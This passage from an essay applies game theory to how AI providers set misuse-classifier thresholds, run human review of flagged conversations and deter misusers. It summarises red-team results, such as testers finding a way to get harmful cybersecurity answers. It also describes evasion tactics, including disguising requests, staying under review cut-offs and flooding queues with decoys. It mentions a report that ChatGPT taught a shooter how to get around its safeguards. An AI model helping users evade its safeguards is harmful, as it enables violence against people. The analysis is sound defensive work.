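The medium threshold is best for today's traffic, but the low one is best once misusers reword their requests, because in this example they have to disguise a request much more heavily to score below it. A provider that chose its threshold using last month's logs would pick the medium one and, after misusers adapted, incur a loss of 22,000 instead of 16,000.

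Misusers' responses can also favour a higher threshold. Suppose the provider loses 1,000 from each missed query and nobody rewords their queries, but each misuser gains 10 from a success and loses 3 if the provider catches the attempt. On today's traffic the low threshold is best, with a total loss of 15,000 compared with 22,000 for the medium one. But at the medium threshold's 80% recall, an attempt is worth −0.4 to the misuser, so anyone who knows the odds gives up. The loss at the medium threshold then falls to 2,000, and the low threshold would add 8,000 false flags without preventing any more misuse.

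The choice also depends on what happens to a flagged query. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5 system card that choosing only between answering and refusing works badly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI therefore trained the model to be as helpful as it safely can. If a provider treated flagged queries this way and halved the cost of a false flag, the low threshold in the table would be best even on today's traffic, at 7,000 compared with 9,000.

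### How much recall it takes to deter someone

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compared these two ways of choosing a threshold for software that detects fraud. In their game, a firm chooses a recall, accepts the false-positive rate that comes with it, and decides how often to investigate users with and without flags. Each user then decides whether to commit fraud, which brings a benefit *μ* and, if the firm detects it, a penalty *β*. If the firm investigates every flag and nobody else,

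user's expected payoff from fraud = *μ* − *β* × recall

This is zero when recall equals *μ*/*β*. The firm does best by setting recall at that level and no higher, and fraud stops.

In the earlier example with three domains, a misuser gained 10 from an uncaught weapons request and lost 2 from a caught one, so *μ* is 10 and *β* is 12. Deterring that misuser requires a recall of 83%. If the provider only blocks the request, *β* is no larger than *μ* and the required recall is 100%, which no classifier achieves. With a sanction of 40, the required recall is 20%. A heavier sanction therefore lets the provider raise its threshold and flag fewer harmless users, although it does more harm to those who are still flagged.

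van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, corrected part of the argument. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan had reasoned about recall slightly above *μ*/*β*, but no best choice exists there, because the firm can always save a little by going slightly lower. The equilibrium is at exactly *μ*/*β*, where the user is indifferent and chooses not to commit fraud. van Binsbergen and Marx also showed that ordinary decision analysis gives the same answer if the analyst includes the user's response. A provider can therefore use its usual methods, as long as it doesn't treat the amount of misuse as fixed.

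According to Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, firms that treat their fraud rate as fixed often choose a threshold that is too strict or too lenient, and usually pay more as a result. But Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge that it is easier for a firm to estimate its fraud rate than to estimate what fraud is worth to each user.

If a threshold deterred all misuse, every flag would be a false positive. A provider that judged the threshold by the share of correct flags would conclude that it was useless and raise it, and the misusers would come back. In practice, misusers differ in what they have to gain and lose, so some would keep trying at any threshold.

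### Spam filters that allow for rewording

Rewording, which the fraud game leaves out, is central to *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011). An email provider commits to a spam filter, and senders who know the filter alter their messages to get past it. Senders face a penalty that rises with the square of the change, since a spammer who changes too much loses the sales pitch. In one version of the game, the solution is an ordinary filter with a wider safety margin for spam than for harmless mail. The smaller the penalty for altering a message, the wider the margin.

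They trained filters on 400 of the oldest messages in each of four email collections and tested them on later mail, which in one collection covered about seven years. The score combined recall with the share of flags that were correct. Their most successful filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method, in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. It had little advantage on a collection that covered only a few months, probably because the spam had not changed much, and its advantage also shrank as the filters got more training data. The version that assumed senders wanted their mail delivered won 48 comparisons and lost 9 against another that assumed they wanted only to harm the email provider.

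These results are less relevant to commitment than they seem, because the spammers wrote their messages before the researchers trained the filters and so could not have been responding to the filters. In the test, the game-based filters handled several years of change in spam better. A provider could also handle that change by retraining its filter every few weeks, which the researchers did not test.

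Disguising a request to an AI service can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of disguise to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second method removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. A threshold that forces misusers into heavy disguises can therefore reduce harm even when it fails to stop them. But the difference between the two methods suggests that misusers could find others that reduce accuracy less, and a more capable model may still be dangerous after losing part of its ability.

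### Why equal recall can be wasteful

If a provider aims for the same recall in every domain, a misuser will tend to choose the domain where success is worth most. Suppose success is worth 10 to a misuser in one domain and 4 in another, and failure is worth 0. With 90% recall in both, an attempt is worth 1 on average in the first domain and 0.4 in the second, so the misuser chooses the first. Recall in the second could fall to 75% before the two became equally attractive, because a 25% chance of gaining 4 is also worth 1. Raising recall there from 75% to 90% therefore adds false flags without reducing what this misuser can expect to gain.

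The provider could use those false flags to lower the threshold in the first domain. With recall of 92.5% there and about 81% in the second, an attempt in either would be worth only 0.75 to an attacker. This is the ORIGAMI method with false flags in place of guards. But each extra point of recall usually adds more false flags than the one before, so the budget runs out faster in a domain where harmful and harmless queries look alike.

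The calculation assumes that the misuser makes one attempt. Suppose the misuser rewords the request until it succeeds, each attempt takes effort worth 0.5, and the attempts are independent. At miss rates of 10% and 25%, success takes an average of ten attempts in the first domain and four in the second, so the misuser's average gains after subtracting effort are 5 and 2. Recall in the first domain would have to be about 94% to make the two domains equally attractive. If some misusers care only about the second domain, lowering recall there lets more of their requests through.

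### Screening people by risk group

Airport screeners also have to find a few dangerous people among many harmless ones. The TSA screens about 800 million passengers a year. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) presents a model developed with the TSA, called a threat screening game. Every passenger must be checked, but some combinations of machines detect more than others, and each machine can handle only so many people an hour. The screener groups passengers by risk level and flight, and commits to a random mix of checks for each group. An attacker who knows the mix chooses a flight, a time and a weapon, but cannot choose the risk level the TSA assigns.

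In a small example, nine passengers fall into three groups, and two machines can check six people each. That makes 12 checks for nine people, so three passengers can go through both machines. Solving the game determines how to divide those second checks among the groups.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on simulated airports with random payoffs. Grouping passengers by both risk and flight gave the screener the highest payoff. Grouping by risk alone, or treating everyone the same, protected some flights well and left others exposed. Finer groups could not have done worse in this model, because the screener can ignore the extra information, so we can't infer much from the result about how much they would help at a real airport. Perrault and colleagues report that researchers have since tested such games with real airport data. They also note that an attacker may arrive when the checkpoint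 is busy. A misuser could similarly wait for the surge in traffic when a popular new model is released.

Stricter screening also makes passengers wait longer. In *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agency sets the highest risk it will accept, and the method then minimises delay. Anthropic did the reverse with its classifiers, fixing the refusal rate and accepting the recall that resulted. The 2019 paper proves that for any weight the agency might give to delay, some limit on risk leads to the same strategy. A company that fixes a refusal rate is likewise deciding roughly how much misuse it will accept to avoid refusing a harmless user, whether or not it states the amount.

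Providers have begun to vary their strictness by user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to be able to refuse more kinds of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also lets verified security professionals use GPT-5.5 for some work that its monitor blocks for other people. The airport model assumes that attackers cannot change their risk level, but a misuser can open a new account or steal a trusted one. This makes it riskier for a provider to relax its checks on users who look safe.

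### What providers have published

Providers publish more about refusals and computing overhead than about recall on real traffic, which is hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful queries the classifiers missed. *Exstill* cites a test of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic ran 10,000 synthetic attacks against a model with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

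Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that training a classifier on examples of harmless topics improved its robustness by over 40%. This is probably because Anthropic sets its thresholds using harmless queries. If the classifier gives those queries lower scores, Anthropic can lower the threshold without refusing more of them.

The table compares four later versions. Paid testers looked for weaknesses by trying to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counts as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

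| System | Compute, relative to the first | Production queries refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for query and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

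The probe in the last row is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations. The compute savings are very large, but the evidence that the last system is also the most robust is much weaker. A single success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the observed rates for the other three systems. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed between some of the tests.

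OpenAI has published similar figures. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the monitor for ChatGPT agent scored 84% on one set of test queries in 2025. It also reports that the model's own training prevented bad answers to 88% of the queries in a second set and 97% in a third.

A classifier can have high recall on a fixed set of attacks and still fail within a day against someone who keeps adapting. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI screens cybersecurity queries with a two-stage system like the one it uses for biology. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a method that got harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. That version blocked every serious attack that other outside testers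 had found and verified, but OpenAI knew about those attacks by then.

### What remains scarce when a classifier checks everything

A probe can check every query with very little computation, so there may seem to be nothing left to allocate. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a piece of text), compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

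In a security game, coverage matters because it stops attacks. If a probe checks every weapons query but misses a tenth of the harmful ones, effective coverage of that domain is 90%, and less once misusers adapt. The provider can raise coverage by sending doubtful cases to a better classifier that takes too much compute to run on everything. In Anthropic's final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage, which would be about 550,000 queries a day on a service that receives ten million.

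This choice matters more when the first stage uses less compute. When the small classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute, doubling the number of queries it passed on would have raised the total by only 23%. With a probe as the first stage, the second stage uses nearly all of the compute, so doubling that number would almost double the total.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, which sends a query to a more expensive language model only if its score falls between them. A provider could widen that band in the domains that attract misusers most and narrow it in the others. This is close to the original allocation problem, with calls to the language model as the scarce resource. The provider could also cover queries below the lower threshold by sending a random sample of them to the language model.

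A provider with enough money can avoid this allocation by running one large classifier on every exchange. Doing so took about 40 times as much compute as Anthropic's final system, which may be acceptable for the most dangerous domains. OpenAI similarly uses software tools to monitor all of Astra's work in case the model itself misbehaves, and acknowledges that this takes significant compute.

More compute does not remove the trade-off between recall and false flags, though. Even if classifiers took no compute to run, the provider would still have to decide how many harmless users to refuse in each domain. If it wants people to check the refusals, it also has to choose which ones they read first.

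## Human review of flagged conversations

Human review is the part of AI monitoring that most resembles the original security games. A provider has a few reviewers and far more flags than they can read, and a misuser who can predict their choices knows which flags they will skip. Unlike an airport guard, who may stop an attack, a reviewer usually sees a conversation after it has ended. Review therefore protects people mainly through what the provider does next, such as banning the account or calling the police.

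### Choosing a punishment as well as an inspection rate

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, added punishment to the security game. Their main example is a hospital that lets its staff open patients' records and checks afterwards whether they had a good reason. The hospital chooses the probability *p* of checking each kind of access, and a punishment *x* for anyone it catches. An employee who snoops can expect

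*p* × (payoff if checked − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if not checked)

A harsh punishment also harms the hospital, even if no one is ever caught, because it makes staff fearful and less productive. Outsiders such as journalists expose the violations that the hospital misses, and these harm it more than the violations it finds itself.

Choosing both numbers makes the game harder to solve. With a fixed punishment, it is an ordinary security game. But the hospital's payoff can rise and fall several times as the punishment increases, so raising the punishment until the payoff stops improving may miss the best level. Blocki and colleagues devised an efficient method that gets as close to the best choice as the hospital wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several auditors who can each check only some cases, such as managers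 who review only their own staff. A provider whose biology specialists cannot judge malware has the same constraint.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a simple formula for how much inspection is enough. They study people who may lie to get a payment, for example from a US benefits programme that accepts only applicants with less than $2,000 in assets. The inspection probability that leaves a cheat with an expected payoff of *u* is

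(gain − *u*) / penalty

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 200, inspecting 5% of claims removes the incentive to cheat, because 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0. This is the ORIGAMI coverage formula again, with the gap between the uncaught and caught payoffs written as a penalty. For an AI provider, the 5% has to be the chance of catching misuse after allowing for what its classifier and reviewers miss. If the classifier flags 95% of harmful queries and reviewers recognise 80% of those they read, the provider would have to review about 6.6% of flagged queries.

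At exactly 5%, the cheat is indifferent. Most work on security games assumes that an indifferent attacker does what is best for the defender, but Das and colleagues assume the attacker does what is worst for the defender. In one of their examples, the agency gets 0.25 if it inspects exactly at the threshold and almost 1.88 if it inspects very slightly more.

Another problem is that a fixed number of inspections deters lying less as more people claim the higher payment. Suppose an agency can make 400 inspections, and an applicant gains 10 by lying but faces a penalty of 200 if caught. If 1,000 people claim the higher payment, the agency inspects 40% of them, and the expected penalty for lying is 80. If 10,000 people claim it, the agency inspects only 4%, and the expected penalty falls to 8, which is less than the gain. Das and colleagues prove that when the budget is too small, everyone lying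 is a stable outcome whatever the agency's policy. In this example, the agency would need more than 500 inspections to rule that out.

### When more review does harm

Das and colleagues also find that a heavier penalty never makes the agency worse off. But in their model inspections never lead to false accusations, while human reviewers sometimes accuse honest users.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) allows for such mistakes and lets a firm design its classifier and its audits together. In its example, a loan applicant gains 1 if accepted and loses 1 if caught faking. Earning a real credential costs the applicant 0.6, and inventing assets costs 0.2. If the lender checks 5% of asset claims, the risk adds only 0.1 to the cost of faking, so the applicant fakes. If it checks 40%, the risk adds 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

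Without audits, a lender might have to ignore what applicants say about their assets, even though honest answers are informative. AI providers have a similar problem with what users say about themselves. Someone who claims to be a security researcher may be more likely to be harmless, but anyone can make the claim. A provider that verifies some of these claims can give them more weight.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm's best inspection policy can leave some cheating in place. If people differ in how much they lose when caught, a uniform inspection rate deters those with the most to lose, and deterring the rest may not be worthwhile. Once the firm has deterred the cheating it set out to stop, further inspections only add false accusations.

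They also find that a firm and a social planner would choose different mixes of inspection and punishment. Suppose misuse is worth 10 to the person doing it. Reviewing 5% of flags with a penalty of 200 deters it, and so does reviewing 50% with a penalty of 20. If reviewers wrongly penalise 1% of the harmless conversations they read, and there are 10,000 harmless flags, the first policy penalises five innocent people by 200 each and the second penalises 50 by 20 each. Innocent people bear a total penalty of 1,000 under either policy, but the first needs only a tenth as many reviewers.

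The milder policy does less harm only if harm grows faster than the penalty, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume. Their assumption seems reasonable for AI services, since a permanent ban could ruin someone whose business depends on the service, while a day's suspension is mostly an annoyance. But a provider that isn't harmed by its own false accusations still has a reason to choose harsh penalties and few reviewers.

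### Dividing 500 reviews among 10,095 flags

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 95 harmful queries and 10,000 harmless ones a day. Suppose the provider has five reviewers, who together can read about 500 of these flags a day. If they read the 500 with the highest scores, 9,595 go unread, and a misuser who learns roughly where the cut-off lies can stay below it indefinitely.

The provider could instead review the 400 highest-scoring flags and a random sample of 100 from the rest. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 60 of the harmful flags are in the top 400, five are in the next 100, and 30 are lower down. In the last column, misusers have learned to keep all their flags out of the top 400 or 500.

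| Daily reviews | Harmful flags found today | Found after misusers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 500 highest scores | 65 | 0 |
| 400 highest, 100 random from the rest | 60 | 1 |
| 500 at random | 5 | 5 |

On today's traffic, using the random sample means reviewers miss about five harmful flags a day that they would otherwise have found, while the sample itself finds roughly one every three days. It also offers little protection against a single query, because reviewers read only about 1% of the lower flags. By the formula above, deterring someone who gains 10 from one such query would take a penalty of nearly 1,000.

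It works much better against persistent misuse. If someone accumulates 200 of these lower flags, there is an 87% chance that a reviewer reads at least one.

Reading the top of the queue is useful partly because it forces misusers to disguise their requests to keep their scores low, which can make the answers less useful to them. Choosing all 500 at random looks best once misusers have adapted, but it would remove their reason to disguise their requests.

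The provider can sample some domains more heavily than others. Suppose 1,000 of the lower flags concern weapons, and the provider uses 80 of its 100 random reviews on them. Reviewers would read 8% of the weapons flags, so 25 of these flags would carry the same 87% risk as 200 did before. They would read only about 0.2% of the other lower flags.

If a language model reads the whole queue first and passes the worst cases to people, misusers can learn which kinds of cases it consistently dismisses by mistake. People would therefore still need to read a random sample of what it dismisses.

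### Ranking alerts in computer security and hospitals

Security teams have had similar queues for years. The US Air Force's networks generate millions of alerts a day, and thousands remain after automatic screening. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, models the review of such alerts as a Stackelberg game in which the defender randomly assigns them to analysts with different speeds and skills.

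They proved that finding the best assignment is NP-hard even with one analyst, because some alerts take longer than others. If each analyst spends the same time on every alert, the problem becomes easy. Conversations vary a lot in length, so a provider may face more of the computational difficulties of scheduling air marshals than it first seems. However, approximate methods lost little in quality. The model is also limited, as *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) points out, to a single round with a fixed number of analysts and alerts.

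Three other papers tested game-based review on larger sets of records. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied access to patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where an alert might mean an employee had opened a colleague's or neighbour's record. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) added warnings at the same hospital. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) looked at network intrusions and credit card fraud.

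| Setting | Data | Compared with | Result for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 28 workdays of access logs | Random order, random limits, most damaging type first | Lowest loss for the auditor |
| Hospital records, with warnings | 10 million accesses, over 26,000 alerts | Games without warnings | Consistently better |
| Network intrusions | Recorded traffic and seven kinds of attack | Equal shares, the software's own priorities | 50% better than equal shares |
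| Card fraud | 284,807 transactions | Equal shares, two earlier games | Usually at least 25% better |

In the first hospital test, reading the most damaging type of alert first did very badly because employees could predict it. The game's policy deterred every simulated employee once the auditor could read just over a fifth of the average number of alerts. That fraction depends on payoffs that the team admits were ad hoc, with a penalty of 15 and gains of 10 to 27.

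The hospital warnings resemble the air marshal announcements described earlier. The system tells an employee that an access may be audited, and the employee can then back out. But the hospital decides what to audit only at the end of the day, so it has no private information about audits to exploit when it gives the warning. In the model, the hospital incurs a loss when a warning scares off staff who had a good reason to open the record.

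Fixed priorities also did worse than equal shares in the intrusion test, partly because the high-priority alerts were more often false. A botnet attack raised 58 alerts of the two high-priority types, among about 48,100 false ones, and 106 alerts of a low-priority type, among 7,300 false ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 random alerts from the high-priority types would find about one from the botnet, compared with 14 from the low-priority type. An AI provider could likewise learn more from a flag that rarely goes off by mistake than from one that sounds more serious.

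Tong and colleagues' method adjusts the policy to the number of alerts of each type currently waiting. It trains a simulated attacker against the defender's policy, trains a new policy against that attacker, and repeats. The two earlier games covered only the current period and sometimes did worse on card fraud than equal shares, so using game theory does not guarantee better results than a simple random rule.

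The researchers simulated the attackers' choices in all of these tests, usually assuming that attackers knew the defender's policy and responded to it as well as they could. When Tong and colleagues tried simpler attackers, their method still did best against intrusions, but one of the earlier games beat it by 8–13% in some of the card fraud tests. The results are good evidence against fixed priorities, but weaker evidence of how much a provider would gain against real misusers, who may not behave like any of the simulated ones.

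### Decoys and reviewers' mistakes

A misuser can also try to fill the queue with decoys. Suppose someone adds 10,000 harmless queries that are just suspicious enough to be flagged. The chance that a reviewer reads a given lower-ranked flag falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of catching the person with 200 flags falls from 87% to 64%. If the decoys scored higher than everything else, 400 would be enough to fill the top of the queue.

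Yan and colleagues assume that hospital employees will not manipulate the alerts, because they would lose more by doing so than they could gain from snooping. That is sensible for an employee who has to open each record under their own name, but someone misusing an AI service can use a program to send it thousands of decoys.

The provider can make decoys more expensive by giving each account one place in the queue, however many flags it has. At the invented price of $20 an account used earlier, 10,000 decoys would then cost $200,000. The provider can also group near-identical queries and read one from each group. These measures are less useful when the extra flags come from real people, for example after a news story prompts many users to ask about the same poison. The provider then needs more reviewers for a while, or each flag will get less attention.

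Reviewers also make mistakes. Schlenker and colleagues represent an analyst's skill as a number that multiplies the chance of detection. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they read, the chance of catching the person with 200 flags falls only from 87% to 81%.

Mistakes about harmless users matter more. Suppose reviewers misjudge 2% of harmless conversations as harmful. Among the 400 highest-scoring conversations, they would correctly identify 48 misusers a day and wrongly accuse about seven people. In the random sample of 100, they would wrongly accuse two people a day and correctly identify a misuser only once every three or four days. Most sanctions from the random sample would therefore fall on innocent people.

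A second reviewer could check each accusation before the provider acts. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, wrong accusations from the random sample fall to about one every 25 days, while correct ones fall only to about one every four days. This takes two or three extra readings a day. But the second reviewer will often be confused by the same conversations, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. The provider can measure both kinds of error by adding test conversations with known answers to the queue.

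### What providers disclose, and the Tumbler Ridge case

Providers have disclosed more about the results of review than about how it works. OpenAI could have made its more than 200 police referrals in one quarter whether staff read nearly every serious flag or only one in a hundred. To work out the risk of being caught, an outsider would need to know how many flags there were, how many of them staff read, and what share led to a ban or a referral.

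OpenAI has drawn particular attention for its decisions about the account of an 18-year-old who, on 10 February 2026, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then an educational assistant and five students at a school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says OpenAI's safety team had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company did not alert the police.

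The reason OpenAI did not tell the police is disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes lawsuits alleging that staff recommended telling the police and that the company's global affairs team rejected the idea. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the failure to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. It is seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

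Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that a journalist who revealed some of the conversations learned that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, the flags may have given reviewers incomplete information.

If the lawsuits are right, allocating reviewers better would not have helped, because the conversations had already reached people who wanted to act. In a security game, covering a target is enough to give the defender the better payoff. Here the company had covered the target, but the outcome depended on whether it then acted, a decision the game leaves out.

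Deciding whom to report to the police is hard even for a careful company. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 users a year who talk about violence, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. If reviewers recognise eight of the ten and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will report eight future attackers and about 500 people who would not have attacked anyone. A visit from armed police can itself be dangerous. But a company facing lawsuits over the reports it failed to make has a strong incentive to report too many people, especially if it faces little penalty for mistaken reports.

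### Privacy

Wider review also means strangers read more private conversations. In the queue above, 440 of the 500 conversations reviewers read each day are harmless, or about 160,000 a year. The random sample is especially hard to justify to the people in it, since nearly all of them did nothing wrong and their conversations did not score highly. As with identity checks, some users might stop asking about sensitive subjects.

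The provider can limit the intrusion by hiding names and showing reviewers only the flagged exchange at first. But a novelist's question about a murder may look alarming without the rest of the conversation. The provider could let reviewers request the rest when they need it, and keep a record of each request.

Providers also need to monitor their reviewers, because someone with access to millions of conversations could snoop much as the hospital staff in the audit games could. A provider that hires more people to review conversations for misuse must therefore spend more on auditing its reviewers.

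## Deterrence and where misusers go instead

Harmless users bear much of the burden of closer review, so its effect on misusers matters. Monitoring can stop misuse, deter it or displace it. In the example with three domains, coverage of 0.61 for weapons and 0.39 for malware moves the misuser from weapons to malware and stops 39% of the malware requests, but it deters nobody. A provider will struggle to tell deterrence from displacement in its own records, because a misuser who gives up and one who switches to a rival company both disappear from them.

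### What it takes to make a misuser leave

A weapons request becomes worthless to the misuser at a coverage of 0.83, a malware request at 0.75, and a spam request at 0.5. The table shows how the total coverage needed changes with the penalty for being caught and with the outside option, which is what the misuser can still achieve without this provider.

| Cost of being caught | Outside option | Weapons | Malware | Spam | Total coverage |
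|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.93 |
| 2 | None | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| 10 | None | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 3, lost if caught | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3, kept if caught | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.38 |

Raising the penalty for being caught from 2 to 10 halves the monitoring needed to deter a misuser. An outside option worth 3 to the misuser has a similar effect, because the provider only has to make its own service less attractive than the alternative. But the misuser then switches to that alternative and still gains 3.

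The last row is more realistic than the one above it. A banned misuser can still run a model at home, so someone with a good alternative risks little by trying the provider first. A misuser who can profit from the provider and the alternative at once has no reason to choose between them, and full deterrence again takes 2.08.

How much harm the misuser does elsewhere depends on the outside option. An option worth 3 to the misuser could be a 30% chance of success with weapons or a 50% chance with malware. If the provider's losses given earlier, 100 for weapons and 5 for malware, also measure the harm to everyone, the expected harm is 30 with weapons and 2.5 with malware.

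In the first case, the provider could reduce expected harm by keeping the misuser on its service. With coverage of 0.64 for weapons and 0.36 for malware, a malware request is worth 3.12 to the misuser, who therefore stays, and the expected harm is 3.2. This policy would be awkward for a company to explain, and the provider would need to know the misuser's payoffs far more precisely than it can. But a provider that counts only misuse on its own service would see the misuser's departure as a success.

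### What a ban costs, and certainty against severity

An anonymous user who is banned loses some time and the price of another account, while an organisation registered under its own name may lose a tool its business depends on. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A police report can still affect a misuser who moves to another service, but only if the police can identify them.

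In the standard game, harsh punishment can make up for rare inspection. In the earlier audit example, a 5% chance of a penalty of 200 deterred misuse as well as a 50% chance of a penalty of 20. But criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of being caught deters real offenders more reliably than a longer sentence does. Many offenders don't know what the sentence is, and it comes long after the crime.

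The poaching experiment described earlier suggests another reason, since players paid little attention to differences between low and moderate coverage. If a misuser treats a 5% chance as 2%, a weapons request under the harsh policy seems worth 6 to them instead of 0.

The comparison with prison is limited, though, because research on severity mostly compares long sentences with longer ones, whereas a ban barely affects an anonymous user. Replacing a trivial sanction with one that hurts could deter misuse more than one would expect from the research on sentencing.

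### Making attacks unprofitable by finding and fixing weaknesses

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study deterrence without punishment. In their game, a defender and an attacker race to find a weakness in an AI system. The defender commits to a discovery rate, which is how fast its testers find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and a repair rate, which is how fast it closes a weakness already in use. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to spend searching. Since the attacker profits only while the weakness stays open, fast repair makes winning the race less valuable. The attacker stops searching when

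discovery rate × repair rate ≥ *θ*

where *θ* is the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by search productivity and divided by the cost of search effort. Below that point,

probability of compromise = 1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate / *θ*)

Suppose *θ* is 100 and the defender discovers weaknesses at a rate of 4 a month and repairs them at 9 a month. The product of these rates is 36, and the probability of compromise is 0.40. To stop the attack through repair alone, the defender would have to raise the repair rate to 25 a month. Swapping the two original rates would leave the probability at 0.40, but an average compromise would last about a week instead of three or four days.

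Better testing can at first make an attacker try harder. With a repair rate of 9, raising the discovery rate from 1 to about 2.8 increases the attacker's search effort by about a fifth, while lowering the chance of compromise from 70% to 50%. A rise in attempts after a provider improves its testing therefore does not necessarily mean that the testing has failed.

In this model, an attacker who stays away gets nothing. At rates of 4 and 9, the attacker's profit after search costs is 16% of the value of an average compromise. An attacker who could gain more than that elsewhere would leave well before the product of the two rates reached 100.

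A defender may rationally stop short of deterrence because the last steps toward it cost more than they save. Suppose a month of compromise costs the provider 1,000, the repair rate stays at 9, and each extra unit of discovery costs 6.

| Discovery rate | Chance of compromise | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no increase) | 40% | 0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 7.7 | 17% | 22.3 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
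| 11.1 (full deterrence) | 0% | 42.7 | 0 | 42.7 |

The middle option costs the least, so the provider accepts that attacks will continue. Majumdar and Chavan show that, with the repair rate fixed, full deterrence is worthwhile only if each extra unit of discovery costs no more than the defender's loss per unit of time divided by 2*θ*. That threshold is 5 here. If each extra unit costs 8.33 or more, the provider should not add any discovery.

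These limits are based only on the provider's own losses. If a month of compromise also costs other people 9,000, full deterrence benefits society at any price up to 50 a unit, ten times the most the provider would pay.

A defender who can also buy faster repair may do much better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where the attacker's search cost is low, spending on repair instead of discovery cut the expected duration of compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 time units and the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, not from data on real attacks.

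They also prove that continued testing eventually closes every weakness on a finite list, if each open weakness has some minimum chance of being found in every round and no update reopens a closed one. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,150 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that all are closed. If the list keeps growing, as it might when a provider allows longer conversations, the defender eventually closes each weakness, but some may always be open.

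The game fits fraud fairly well, because a fraudster profits for as long as a method works. It fits poorly when one answer is enough to do the harm, because the attacker then keeps most of the gain no matter how quickly the provider fixes the weakness.

### Turning lost time into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues estimate how much harm remains when safeguards slow people down. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit, concerns novices with less than $30,000. Testers record how long it takes to get harmful requests fulfilled, and the provider adds time for each ban. A separate team estimates that extra time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team cannot use.

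The provider then puts these times into what the paper calls an uplift model. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both with no AI assistant and with an unprotected one. Then

expected yearly harm = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

Safeguards make misuse take longer. If they double the time it takes, someone who spends six months gets only as far as they would have in three months with an unprotected assistant. The table gives an invented example with 100 attempts a year, half by people who will spend one month and half by people who will spend six.

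| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after one month | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance of success after six months | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.55 | 3 | 1.45 |

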